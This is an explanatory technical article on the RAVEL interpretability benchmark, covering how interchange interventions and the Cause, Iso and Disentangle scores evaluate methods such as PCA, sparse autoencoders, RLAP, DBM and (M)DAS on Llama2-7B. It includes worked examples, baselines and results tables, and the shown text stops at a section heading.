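# RAVEL: testing whether interpretability methods can separate the attributes of an entity

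## What RAVEL tests and how it scores a method

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) is a benchmark for interpretability methods, which researchers use to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It covers one narrow, easily checked skill. A language model that completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe" can also give the country and language of Paris, so its internal state must carry those facts somewhere. RAVEL tests whether a method can find the part of that state that carries the continent and change it so that the model answers "Asia" but still answers "France" and "French" to the other prompts.

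In RAVEL, Paris is an entity, and continent, country and language are attributes. Each attribute has a value for each entity. For Paris, the values are Europe, France and French.

### Why single neurons will not do

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it has one list of numbers per token, called the hidden vector. Llama2-7B, the Meta model that Huang and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, and each hidden vector has 4,096 entries. The RAVEL literature calls each entry a neuron. These vectors come from the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to.

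In practice, a single neuron is "polysemantic", meaning it helps represent many concepts, each of which also draws on many other neurons. This makes interpretation harder than it would be if one neuron represented an entity's continent and another its language.

A made-up example with two neurons shows the difficulty. The neurons have values 3 and 1 for Paris, and 1 and −5 for Tokyo. Later layers get the continent from the sum of the two values and the language from their difference (the first minus the second). Paris then has sum 4 and difference 2, and Tokyo has sum −4 and difference 6. Copying Tokyo's first neuron into Paris gives (1, 1), with sum 2 and difference 0, which disturbs both attributes without setting either to Tokyo's value. Copying the second neuron instead fails in the same way. Replacing only the sum in the Paris vector with Tokyo's, while keeping the difference, gives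 (−1, −3). This changes the continent but not the language, even though both neurons have new values.

A featurizer is a function that rewrites a hidden vector in new coordinates in this way, and its inverse turns the coordinates back into a hidden vector. The feature for an attribute is the set of new coordinates that the method identifies as carrying that attribute (the sum, in the toy case). Some featurizers, such as rotations, can be reversed exactly, but others can be reversed only approximately. One of these is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a hidden vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The vector it reconstructs differs somewhat from the original, and this error comes from the method itself.

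Huang and colleagues built the test around four requirements for an interpretability method:

- It should be faithful, meaning that it represents the model accurately.
- It should be causal: it should analyze what the model's components do to its output, where a mere correlation would not count.
- It should be generalizable, so that the effects it finds also hold on similar inputs that the model handles correctly.
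- It should isolate individual concepts.

RAVEL tests the causal requirement by intervening on the model, generalization by using held-out data, and isolation by counting side effects. It does not measure faithfulness separately. The paper argues that a method must be faithful to the model's structure to succeed on RAVEL, but the next sentence recommends favoring methods that disentangle more "assuming methods are faithful". The first claim treats a good score as evidence of faithfulness, while the second assumes faithfulness before considering the score.

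### Entities, attributes and prompts

The dataset has five entity types and 23 attributes, and every entity has a value for every attribute of its type. The last two columns of the table show the part of the dataset that Huang and colleagues kept for their experiments on Llama2-7B.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates | Entities kept | Templates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
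| City | Country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone, continent | 3,552 | 150 | 800 | 90 |
| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 | 600 | 60 |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 | 600 | 40 |
| Physical object | Biological category, color, size, texture | 563 | 60 | 400 | 40 |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 | 400 | 30 |

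The attributes were deliberately chosen to differ a good deal in how closely they are related. A city's country entails its continent, but not the reverse. Its timezone makes the country predictable without entailing it. Latitude and longitude are the most weakly linked of these pairs, but they share an output space, since both are numbers and the same number could be a correct answer for both.

Some attributes entail others, as a city's country entails its continent. To change the continent of Paris but not its country, a method must make the model answer "Asia" to one prompt and "France" to another, a combination that fits no city in the training text. Huang and colleagues accept that some pairs of attributes may not be separable in a given model, and that a perfect result may then be impossible for any method. They count such a failure as a finding about how the model organizes its knowledge.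 A low score on a pair like country and continent could therefore come from a weak method or from a model that stores the two facts together, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

RAVEL uses two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt mentions an entity and stops just before the value of one attribute, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some attribute prompts first give one or two completed examples for other entities. Others look like fragments of JSON, a common text format for structured records, with the city filled in and the continent left blank. An entity prompt mentions the entity without leading up to any of the attributes. The paper's example is "Tokyo is a large city", and Huang and colleagues sampled the prompts they used from Wikipedia. Entity prompts are useful as donors because if a vector from a sentence with no geographical question can still change the model's answer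 to a geographical question, the model must have retrieved the fact when it processed the name.

### Splits and filtering

RAVEL trains each method on one part of the data and scores it on another, in two settings. In the Entity setting, half of the entities are randomly assigned to training, a quarter to development and a quarter to testing, while the prompt templates stay the same. In the Context setting, each attribute's templates are split in the same proportions, while the entities stay the same.

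The Entity setting looks like much the harder of the two for some attributes. The data has only six continents, so every continent in the test set appears many times in training. But the 986 verbs have 986 different past tenses, so a test verb's past tense never appears in training, and a method has to find a feature that works for values outside its training data.

Huang and colleagues then filtered the data by how accurately Llama2-7B answered. If the model already placed a city in the wrong country, it would be unclear what should count as a successful change, and different methods might treat wrong answers differently. For each entity type, they kept the entities and templates on which the model was most accurate. That left 2,800 entities, with average accuracy between 94.3% (Nobel laureates and physical objects) and 97.1% (cities). They counted a latitude or longitude as correct if it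 was within two degrees, and checked by hand whether answers such as a verb's definition were sensible. The filtered set yields roughly 50,000 test pairs in the Entity setting and 98,000 in the Context setting.

Because the filter depends on the model, each new model needs its own version of the benchmark. The raw data has also changed a little, so someone who downloads it today will not get exactly the cities or the split used in the original experiments. The copy described in the *Dataset Card for RAVEL* has 4,137 city records, split into sets of 2,041, 970 and 1,126.

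### One intervention, step by step

The basic operation is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that uses two prompts. The experimenter observes the model's answer to the base prompt, and the source prompt supplies the replacement value. For example, if a method has proposed a featurizer and a continent feature for some layer, the base prompt could be "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt could be "Tokyo is a large city".

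1. Run the model on the source prompt. Take the hidden vector at the last token of "Tokyo" in that layer, apply the featurizer, and record the coordinates that make up the continent feature.
2. Run the model on the base prompt up to the same layer. Take the hidden vector at the last token of "Paris" (Llama2-7B splits the name, so this token is "is") and apply the featurizer.
3. Overwrite the continent coordinates of Paris with those of Tokyo. Leave all the other coordinates as they are, and apply the inverse.
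4. Put the altered vector back in place, let the remaining layers run, and read off the next token.

If the model now outputs "Asia", that is evidence that the feature carries the continent. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with the same feature and source but a different base prompt, "People in Paris speak". This time the procedure should not change the answer, so "French" counts in favor of the method, while "Japanese" would mean that the supposed continent feature also carries the language.

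In symbols, let $\mathcal{M}$ be the model, $F$ the feature, $x$ the base prompt and $x'$ the source prompt, and let $\tau$ pick out the token the model predicts. The result of the intervention is

$$\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F, x, x') = \tau\big(\mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow f'}(x)\big)$$

where $f'$ is the value that $F$ takes when the model runs on $x'$. Taking $f'$ from a real run matters. One could set the coordinates to any numbers at all, but most such settings never arise from any input, and the model's behavior under them would say little about what the feature does in ordinary use.

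The experiments intervene only at the last token of the entity's name, where models of this kind tend to gather information about it. Huang and colleagues call this a simplification for baseline results and expect the best methods to use other tokens too.

Each test case consists of a base prompt, a source prompt, a target attribute and an expected answer. If the base prompt is about the target attribute, the expected answer is the source entity's value for that attribute. Otherwise, it is the base entity's own value for the attribute the prompt is about. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *HyperDAS*. The base prompt is an unfinished sentence about the field that Albert Einstein studied, and the source prompt is a sentence about Poland declaring 2011 the Year of Marie Curie. The answer should change to "chemistry" if the target attribute is field of study, but remain "physics"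 if it is birth year. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write the same rule as a switch between the source's answer and the base's own answer.

A source prompt in *RAVEL* can be a short fragment of Wikipedia text. In one record from the benchmark's code repository, the base prompt gives Rome and Italy as a solved example and ends with "Tokyo is in". The source prompt is "in what is now southern Vancouver". The record lists two targets: "Canada" if the intervention should change the country, and "Japan" if it should not. It also lists the next word in the source passage, "Island", so the passage was about Vancouver Island, not the city. This probably does little harm, because the model reads from left to right and its hidden vector at "Vancouver" cannot depend on a later word.

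### The three scores

The Cause score measures how often the intervention does what it should to the target attribute. For an attribute $A$, with $E$ the base entity and $E'$ the source entity, it is the share of interventions after which the model gives the source entity's value:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F, x, x') = A_{E'}\big]$$

Here $x$ is always a prompt for attribute $A$. The Iso score (for "isolate") uses prompts $x^*$ for the other attributes, and measures how often the model still gives the base entity's value:

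$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F, x^*, x') = A^*_{E}\big]$$

where $k$ is the number of attributes for that entity type. The Disentangle score is the plain average of the two:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\big]$$

Huang and colleagues average a method's scores over the attributes of each entity type, then average over the five types to get the single percentage they report.

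A city has six attributes, so when the target is the continent, the continent prompts account for half of the Disentangle score and each of the other five attributes for a tenth. If intervening on a feature always changes the continent as intended and always changes the timezone too, but affects no other attribute, Cause is 1, Iso is 0.8 and the Disentangle score is 90%. A high score can therefore hide one badly entangled pair of attributes. The average also hides the balance between Cause and Iso. A score of 60% could mean that both are 60%, or that the intervention changes the target in only one case out of five and never has a side effect. For most purposes it is better to look at Cause and Iso separately.

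### What doing nothing would score

A method can get a Disentangle score of about 50% without finding anything. Suppose an intervention has no effect, for instance because its feature is an empty set of coordinates. The model then gives its normal answer to every prompt. On prompts about other attributes, this is the desired result, so Iso is close to 1, reduced only by mistakes the model makes without the intervention. On prompts about the target attribute, the model still gives the base entity's value, so Cause is close to 0. The Disentangle score is the average of Iso and Cause, which is about 50%.

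At the opposite extreme, the experimenter can ignore features and replace the entire hidden vector of Paris with that of Tokyo. If the swap worked perfectly, every attribute would take Tokyo's value, so Cause would be 1 and Iso would be close to 0 except where the two cities share a value. The combined score would again be about 50%, or somewhat more for attributes with few values. The actual scores are lower, at 40.5% in the Entity setting and 39.5% in the Context setting. A likely reason is that the swap changes only one token. Earlier tokens of the name "Paris" are left unchanged, and later tokens may already have copied information from it. The intervention can then be too weak to produce the new value but still strong enough to disrupt the other attributes, lowering both Cause and Iso.

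Muratore and Mathis call the full swap "a rather crude baseline", because one hidden vector should carry more variables than it has dimensions. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes part of RAVEL, explains the failure by the same balance between changing one attribute and preserving the rest. A test needs both Cause and Iso because the full swap would score well on Cause alone, and Iso alone could not distinguish a method that changes only the target attribute from one that changes nothing.

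The 50% score for doing nothing holds only if the two entities in each pair have different values for the target attribute. If the base is Paris and the source is Lyon, the target value for "country" is France either way, so an intervention with no effect passes. Let $s$ be the share of pairs in which both entities have the same value for the target attribute. Doing nothing then has a Cause score of $s$ and a Disentangle score of about $(1+s)/2$. For an attribute with $n$ possible values and entities paired at random, $s$ is at least $1/n$, and it is larger when some values are more common than others.

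Huang and colleagues do not state how they treated such pairs, but their detailed results suggest that they left them out. Differential Binary Masking, one of the methods they tested, learns which neurons to swap. For the size of physical objects, which has only four possible values, swapping the neurons it chose gave an Iso score of 98.0% and a Cause score of 2.0%, so the intervention did almost nothing. With random pairs, it should still have passed at least a quarter of the Cause tests by luck. For texture, which has just two values, luck alone should have given a Cause score of 50%, but the method scored 30.0%. Both Cause scores make sense if the two entities in a Cause pair always had different values. In that case, $s$ is zero and 50% is the right reference point for the published scores.

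The score for doing nothing may differ on other versions of the test. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, plot an "empty intervention" baseline next to their results, which few other users of RAVEL do. Their data consists of 40 cities and 1,600 interventions for each of two attributes, country and continent. Since 1,600 is 40 times 40, they seem to have paired every city with every city, including itself. Doing nothing would then score at least 51% when the target is the country, and about 58% when it is the continent, which has six possible values. A continent score of 55% would therefore be slightly better than doing nothing on the original benchmark, but worse than doing nothing on this one.

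## How each method looks for an attribute, from probes to MDAS

Every method that Huang and colleagues tested works on Llama2-7B's 4,096-entry hidden vector at the last token of an entity's name. The methods differ in the coordinates they use to represent that vector and in how they determine which coordinates carry an attribute such as continent.

The methods also differ in how much information they use. Principal component analysis and the sparse autoencoder build their coordinates from hidden vectors alone. The adversarial probe also uses attribute labels, such as "Europe" for Paris. The masking and alignment methods use the answer the model should give after a swap, which Huang and colleagues call counterfactual supervision.

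### Coordinates built without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all those already found. Huang and colleagues rescaled every neuron to mean zero and variance one, then ran PCA on hidden vectors from the training prompts. The components form an orthogonal matrix, so its inverse recovers the original vector exactly.

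PCA does not label its components, so choosing the ones for "continent" takes a second step. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the continent from the PCA coordinates, with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss and drives many weights to exactly zero. The feature consists of the coordinates whose weights stay above a small threshold, so a weaker penalty gives a larger feature.

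PCA and the sparse autoencoder, which Huang and colleagues list as having no supervision, find their coordinates without it, but the classifier needs attribute labels. Huang and colleagues also tuned the settings of every method, including these two, by its Disentangle score on the development set.

A classifier finds coordinates that predict the attribute, but later layers may use different ones. For example, a coordinate that carries only the country predicts the continent very well, so it can end up in the continent feature. The penalty can also leave out coordinates that matter. If two coordinates carry the same information, the classifier needs only one, and swapping that one alone may not change the answer.

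For PCA, the chosen coordinates seem to have depended little on the attribute. At every feature size, they overlapped heavily with the leading principal components, so the features for different attributes must also have overlapped. This makes it hard to change one attribute without changing others.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses the same selection step on different coordinates. Its encoder turns the 4,096 entries of a hidden vector $\mathbf{h}$ into a list $\mathbf{f}$ of 16,384 entries, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximate vector $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$:

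$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the distance between $\mathbf{h}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ plus an L1 penalty on $\mathbf{f}$, so that only a few entries are active for each input. For each entity type, Huang and colleagues sampled 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity from the training set and trained on the hidden vectors where they would later intervene.

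To intervene, the experimenter encodes both vectors, copies the selected entries from the source list into the base list, and decodes the result. If $S$ is the set of selected entries and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder's direction for entry $i$, the new vector is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i \in S}\big(f_i^{\text{source}} - f_i^{\text{base}}\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

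The sum is the intended change, but the formula adds it to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{base}}$ instead of the true vector. Even if $S$ is empty, the later layers receive only an approximation of the Paris vector, which can itself change an answer that should have stayed the same. Huang and colleagues warn that a larger reconstruction error makes the method less faithful to the model. The other methods they tested don't have this problem because their featurizers are reversible up to rounding.

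### RLAP: finding what a classifier needs

The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) adapts a technique for deleting information. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) removed gender information from word vectors so that no linear classifier could recover it, while changing the vectors as little as possible. They treated this as a game between a classifier that predicts the attribute and an adversary that deletes $k$ directions from the vector to make the prediction fail.

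Let $W$ be a matrix whose $k$ rows are the deleted directions. The rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. The part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies in these directions is then $W^\top W\mathbf{h}$, and deleting it leaves $(I-W^\top W)\mathbf{h}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\theta$ for the classifier's weights and $A_{E_x}$ for the correct attribute value for the entity in prompt $x$, the game is

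$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{W}\,\sum_{x}\mathrm{CE}\Big(\theta^\top (I-W^\top W)\,\mathbf{h}(x),\; A_{E_x}\Big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the classifier gives the correct value a high probability. Training alternates between changing $\theta$ to lower the loss and changing the projection to raise it. The set of exact projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore allow such averages during training, which is why the name includes "relaxed". They advise using the smallest $k$ that works, to limit the damage to the rest of the vector.

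In RAVEL, the $k$ directions become the feature, and the experimenter swaps that part of the vector instead of deleting it. Huang and colleagues tried $k$ = 32, 128, 512 and 2,048. For attributes that a linear classifier could predict well, 32 or 128 usually worked best.

Thorough erasure may conflict with RAVEL's goal of changing one attribute without changing the others. A city's language is a strong clue to its country, so a classifier could still guess the country if the language information remained. To prevent this, the adversary has to delete much of the language information too. Swapping the directions it found would then change both attributes.

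Another, older objection applies to probes in general. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* that a classifier trained on hidden vectors measures only a correlation, so the model may never use the information that the classifier finds.

### DBM: choosing neurons by their effect

De Cao and colleagues instead searched for neurons that change a model's output. They used an LSTM, an older type of language model, with 1,300 hidden units. Their method learned which units to overwrite, and with what values, to switch the model's more probable verb form from singular to plural, or the reverse. Overwriting five units on average was enough in 88.8% of cases.

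Differential Binary Masking (DBM), as Huang and colleagues use it, takes the replacement values from the source prompt and learns only which neurons to swap. Its coordinates are the original neurons. The difficulty is that 4,096 neurons have $2^{4096}$ possible subsets, and gradient descent can't move smoothly from one subset to another. DBM gets around this by giving each neuron an adjustable number $m_i$ that controls how far to swap it:

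$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \big(1-\sigma(\mathbf{m}/T)\big)\circ\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \sigma(\mathbf{m}/T)\circ\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a gate between 0 and 1. A gate of 0 keeps the base value, a gate of 1 takes the source value, and anything in between mixes them. The temperature $T$ falls from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$ during training. As it falls, the gate for a neuron with $m_i = 0.01$ rises from 0.73 to practically 1, and the gate for one with $m_i = -0.01$ drops from 0.27 to practically 0. Early in training, gradient descent can adjust the gates because they have intermediate values. By the end, almost every neuron is either fully swapped or left alone.

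The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction after the swap and the source entity's value, plus a penalty that favors swapping few neurons. Huang and colleagues found that a penalty coefficient of about 0.001 worked best. They write the penalty as the sum of the absolute values of $m_i$. This would pull $m_i$ toward zero, where the gate is half open, so the penalty in the code presumably applies to the gates instead.

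### DAS: choosing directions by their effect

DBM can only pick whole neurons, so it can't separate two attributes that share the same neurons. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) removes this limit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which rotates the base and source vectors into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and rotates back. Gradient descent finds the rotation, while the studied network's weights stay fixed.

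The original version learns a full rotation matrix, which would have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns for Llama2-7B. Huang and colleagues learn only the $k$ directions that they swap. With these as the orthonormal rows of $W$, the intervention is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = (I - W^\top W)\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}$$

The first term is the Paris vector minus its component in the $k$ directions, and the second is the Tokyo vector's component in those directions. RLAP swaps components the same way but finds $W$ through the erasure game.

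A two-neuron example like the earlier one shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model stores a continent value $c$ and a language value $l$ in the vector

$$\mathbf{h} = c\,(1,1) + l\,(1,-1)$$

Let the base vector be $(3,1)$, so that $c=2$ and $l=1$, and let the source vector be $(9,-1)$, so that $c=4$ and $l=5$. We want to change $c$ to 4 and keep $l$ at 1. Swapping the first neuron gives $(9,1)$, which means $c=5$ and $l=4$, so neither value is right.

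Now take $k=1$ and let $W$ have the single row $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$W^\top W = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-W^\top W)\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W\begin{pmatrix}9\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

The sum is $(5,3)$, so $c=4$ and $l=1$, as required. Geiger and colleagues give a similar demonstration with a small network whose weights rotate two inputs by 20 degrees. Swapping single neurons gives wrong answers, but rotating back by 20 degrees before swapping gives the right ones.

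In a real model nobody knows the right direction beforehand. Each training step runs the model on a source prompt and a base prompt, makes the swap with the current $W$, and measures how much probability the model then gives to the source entity's value. The loss for attribute $A$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F_A, x, x'),\, A_{E'}\big)$$

where $F_A$ is the feature for $A$. Training uses the model's output probabilities here, because the single predicted token would give no gradient. The gradient passes back through the later layers to $W$, which is the only thing that changes.

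The number of directions, $k$, is a separate choice. Huang and colleagues tried the same four values as for RLAP, from 32 (under 1% of the dimensions) to 2,048 (half of them). *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the number with a soft mask instead of requiring a manual search.

DAS can also look for several variables at once. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis, where each variable has its own subspace and one leftover subspace holds everything else. A subspace is the set of all vectors that a group of directions can produce. In RAVEL, each attribute has its own $W$, so the leftover part contains all the other attributes, and nothing requires the subspaces for continent and country to be separate.

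### MDAS and MDBM: training against side effects

The DAS loss rewards changing the target attribute but does not penalize changing the others. In the two-neuron example, the direction $(3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$ would give the same Cause loss as the earlier direction on that pair of prompts, as long as the loss depends only on $c$. The difference between the source and base vectors is $(6,-2)$, which lies along this direction, so the swap copies the whole source vector. It gives $c=4$, as required, but also $l=5$.

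More training pairs would rule out the second direction if $c$ and $l$ varied independently, but real attributes often vary together. Two cities on different continents usually have different timezones and often different languages. Large features make this problem worse. With $k=2$ in the example, the swap replaces the entire vector, and the Cause loss is still perfect.

Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, adds a loss for each of the other attributes. The swap uses the same feature, but the base prompt is now about another attribute $A^*$, and the model should still give the base entity's value:

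$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDAS}}(A) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F_A, x^*, x'),\, A^*_E\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of attributes for the entity type, and $x^*$ is a base prompt about $A^*$. In the example, the new term is larger for $(3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$ than for $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, because only the first direction changes $l$.

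Multi-task DBM (MDBM) extends the masking method in the same way. It usually worked better without a sparsity penalty, since swapping fewer neurons already helps protect the other attributes.

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) had already shown, in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, how much such a second goal can matter. They looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable in simple arithmetic problems. They wanted a swap to change the answer when the source prompt gave the variable a different value, but not when the source differed only in using minus instead of plus. A mask trained only on the first goal succeeded on 93% of the tests where the answer should change and 11% of those where it should stay the same. Training on both goals gave 84% and 82%. The first mask selected late feed-forward layers, while the second selected mostly attention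 heads in the middle layers.

The extra term risks favoring a feature that carries almost no information, because such a feature has very few side effects. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained MDAS to isolate the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B. Interventions had the expected result in only 14.3% of held-out cases, and worked mainly between cities that share a language. They conclude that MDAS could isolate the attribute only by collapsing its representation, leaving a feature that separates a few large language groups but does not capture language as a whole.

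### What training costs

Huang and colleagues trained every method on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. They give no time for PCA.

| Method | Training signal | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Hidden vectors only | 100 seconds per pass over 100,000 examples |
| RLAP | Attribute labels | 1 hour per 100 iterations, with $k=128$ |
| DBM, MDBM | Wanted answer after a swap | 35 seconds per 1,000 interventions |
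| DAS, MDAS | Wanted answer after a swap | 50 seconds per 1,000 interventions, with $k=128$ |

DAS is about 50 times slower per example than the SAE. Most of the gap probably arises because DAS has to run the language model and send a gradient back through its later layers at every step, while the SAE trains on stored vectors. The SAE's time also excludes the time needed to extract those vectors.

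### What held-out data can rule out

MDAS optimizes almost exactly the quantity that RAVEL scores. Its loss weights the target attribute against the other attributes as the Disentangle score does. The only difference is that the loss uses probabilities, while the score counts correct answers. PCA, the SAE and RLAP optimize something else, and Huang and colleagues use the benchmark's criterion only to choose these methods' settings. If MDAS beats them, part of the reason could be that its training objective is so close to the score.

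A method could learn which vector belongs to which training city without finding anything that represents continents in general. Testing on held-out entities reveals this, because the method would fail on new cities.

Held-out templates are a weaker check than held-out entities, because the entities are the same in training and testing. Linear classifiers that Huang and colleagues trained on layer 7 predicted a verb's past tense with 100% accuracy on new templates but 0% on new verbs. A classifier with 4,096 inputs can easily learn to recognize 600 verbs and attach the right past tense to each. For a city's continent, which has the same six possible values in training and testing, accuracy on new cities was 96%.

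Testing on new entities also helps guard against lucky finds in a large search space. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on a yes-or-no task. In small networks, DAS found no subspace where swaps gave the wanted answers more often than chance. It did find one when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took the result as a check that DAS does not create new behavior from random structure, but it also shows that a wide layer gives DAS more of that structure to exploit.

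Neither of RAVEL's settings holds out attributes. During training, the Iso loss penalizes changes to five other facts about a city, and the Iso score then checks the same five. If intervening on the continent feature also changed a city's population or mayor, the score would not show it. Every test in both settings is an intervention, so testing on new cities and templates can't establish whether Llama2-7B relies on the same subspace when it answers an ordinary prompt.

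## What the comparison on Llama2-7B found

Huang and colleagues ran every method on Llama2-7B, an old model from 2023. They intervened at layer 16 for cities and at layer 7 for the other four entity types, always at the last token of the name. The test scores come from a single run with the settings that scored best on the development set.

That account comes from the paper's appendix. According to the main text, each method was instead tried at all 32 layers, and the table shows its highest test score. The appendix is more specific and probably right. If the main text is right, the scores are all somewhat too high, because choosing a layer by its test score favors layers that scored well by chance.

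| Method | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Full swap | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |

These are Disentangle scores in percent. An intervention that does nothing would score about 50%, so the full swap, PCA, the SAE and RLAP all did worse than that in the Entity setting. MDAS scored highest in both settings, but its scores are still closer to 50% than to 100%. Each method was run only once, so small gaps like the 0.2 points between the SAE and RLAP mean little.

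The four methods trained on the results of swaps allow a cleaner comparison. Switching from neurons (DBM and MDBM) to directions (DAS and MDAS) adds 4.3 to 11.7 points, while using the multi-task loss adds 1.5 to 8.3. DAS beats MDBM even though MDBM has more supervision. This is good evidence for one of the paper's main conclusions, that interpretability methods need to look for features spread across many neurons.

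Huang and colleagues also conclude that more supervision gives better results, and they link the low scores of PCA and the SAE to earlier findings that disentangled representations are hard to learn without supervision. For the SAE on cities, reconstruction error does not seem to be the main problem. For longitude, its Iso score was 93.3%, so encoding and decoding the vector left nearly all the other answers intact, but its Cause score was only 21.2%, so the selected entries carried too little information about longitude. For country, its Cause score was 70.0% but its Iso score was 40.4%, so the selected entries carried too much information about other attributes.

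### What MDAS gains and what it gives up

The scores for DAS and MDAS in the Entity setting show where the improvement comes from.

| Entity type | DAS Cause | DAS Iso | MDAS Cause | MDAS Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 73.0 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 89.8 |
| Nobel laureate | 36.6 | 74.3 | 34.0 | 87.6 |
| Verb | 52.3 | 51.3 | 8.8 | 90.2 |
| Physical object | 38.1 | 84.0 | 33.9 | 88.0 |
| Occupation | 38.7 | 64.9 | 28.5 | 83.4 |

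MDAS scores best overall only because it has fewer side effects. Its Cause score is lower than that of DAS for every entity type, averaging 32.5% against 47.7%. MDAS therefore changes the target attribute about a third of the time on entities it did not see in training. DAS would be better for someone who mainly wanted to change an attribute reliably.

On verbs, MDAS scores 49.5% overall, about the same as doing nothing. DAS scores higher, at 51.8%, but doesn't isolate anything either. Its past-tense feature has a Cause score of 92.0% and an Iso score of 11.9%, as we would expect if it replaced the whole verb. The MDAS feature has a Cause score of 1.2% and an Iso score of 88.4%. Perhaps the model holds only the verb at this point and works out the past tense when a prompt requires it. There would then be no separate past-tense feature to find. The Context setting fits this explanation, since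 the MDAS Cause score for past tense is still only 17.3% there, even though training and test use the same verbs.

The methods seem to fail differently on the birth years of Nobel laureates. No method got a Cause score above 2.3% in the Entity setting. PCA got that score with an Iso score of 30.8%, so its swap disrupted most of the other answers but almost never transferred the year. Llama2-7B usually answers the birth-year prompts correctly, so earlier tokens of the name may carry some of the information about the year, or the model may retrieve it after layer 7.

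### Predicting an attribute and changing it

A linear classifier predicted the continent of unseen cities with 96% accuracy, but swapping RLAP's continent feature produced the source city's continent in only 21.0% of tests. The two numbers come from different layers (7 for the classifier and 16 for the swap), so they aren't directly comparable.

For physical objects, both numbers come from layer 7, and the gap between them remains. The classifier predicted an object's biological category with 90% accuracy and its size with 86%, while RLAP's Cause scores were 30.6% and 28.5%. This may be partly because RLAP usually swapped few directions for attributes like these. For the past tense of verbs, RLAP's Cause score was higher than the classifier's accuracy. The classifier got 0% on unseen verbs, while RLAP had a Cause score of 87.3% and an Iso score of 15.8%. RLAP's swap seems to have carried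 over most of the verb, which later layers could put into the past tense even though the classifier had never seen the answer.

A high score is much weaker evidence of where the model keeps an attribute when the feature fills half of the vector than when it fills 4%. Huang and colleagues write that MDAS achieves high scores with a feature that takes up 4% of the vector's dimensions. They add in the appendix that DAS and MDAS scored higher on most attributes with larger features, such as 512 or 2,048 directions (12.5% or 50% of the dimensions). They chose the settings by development score, so many of the published results probably come from these larger features.

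### Which attributes separate

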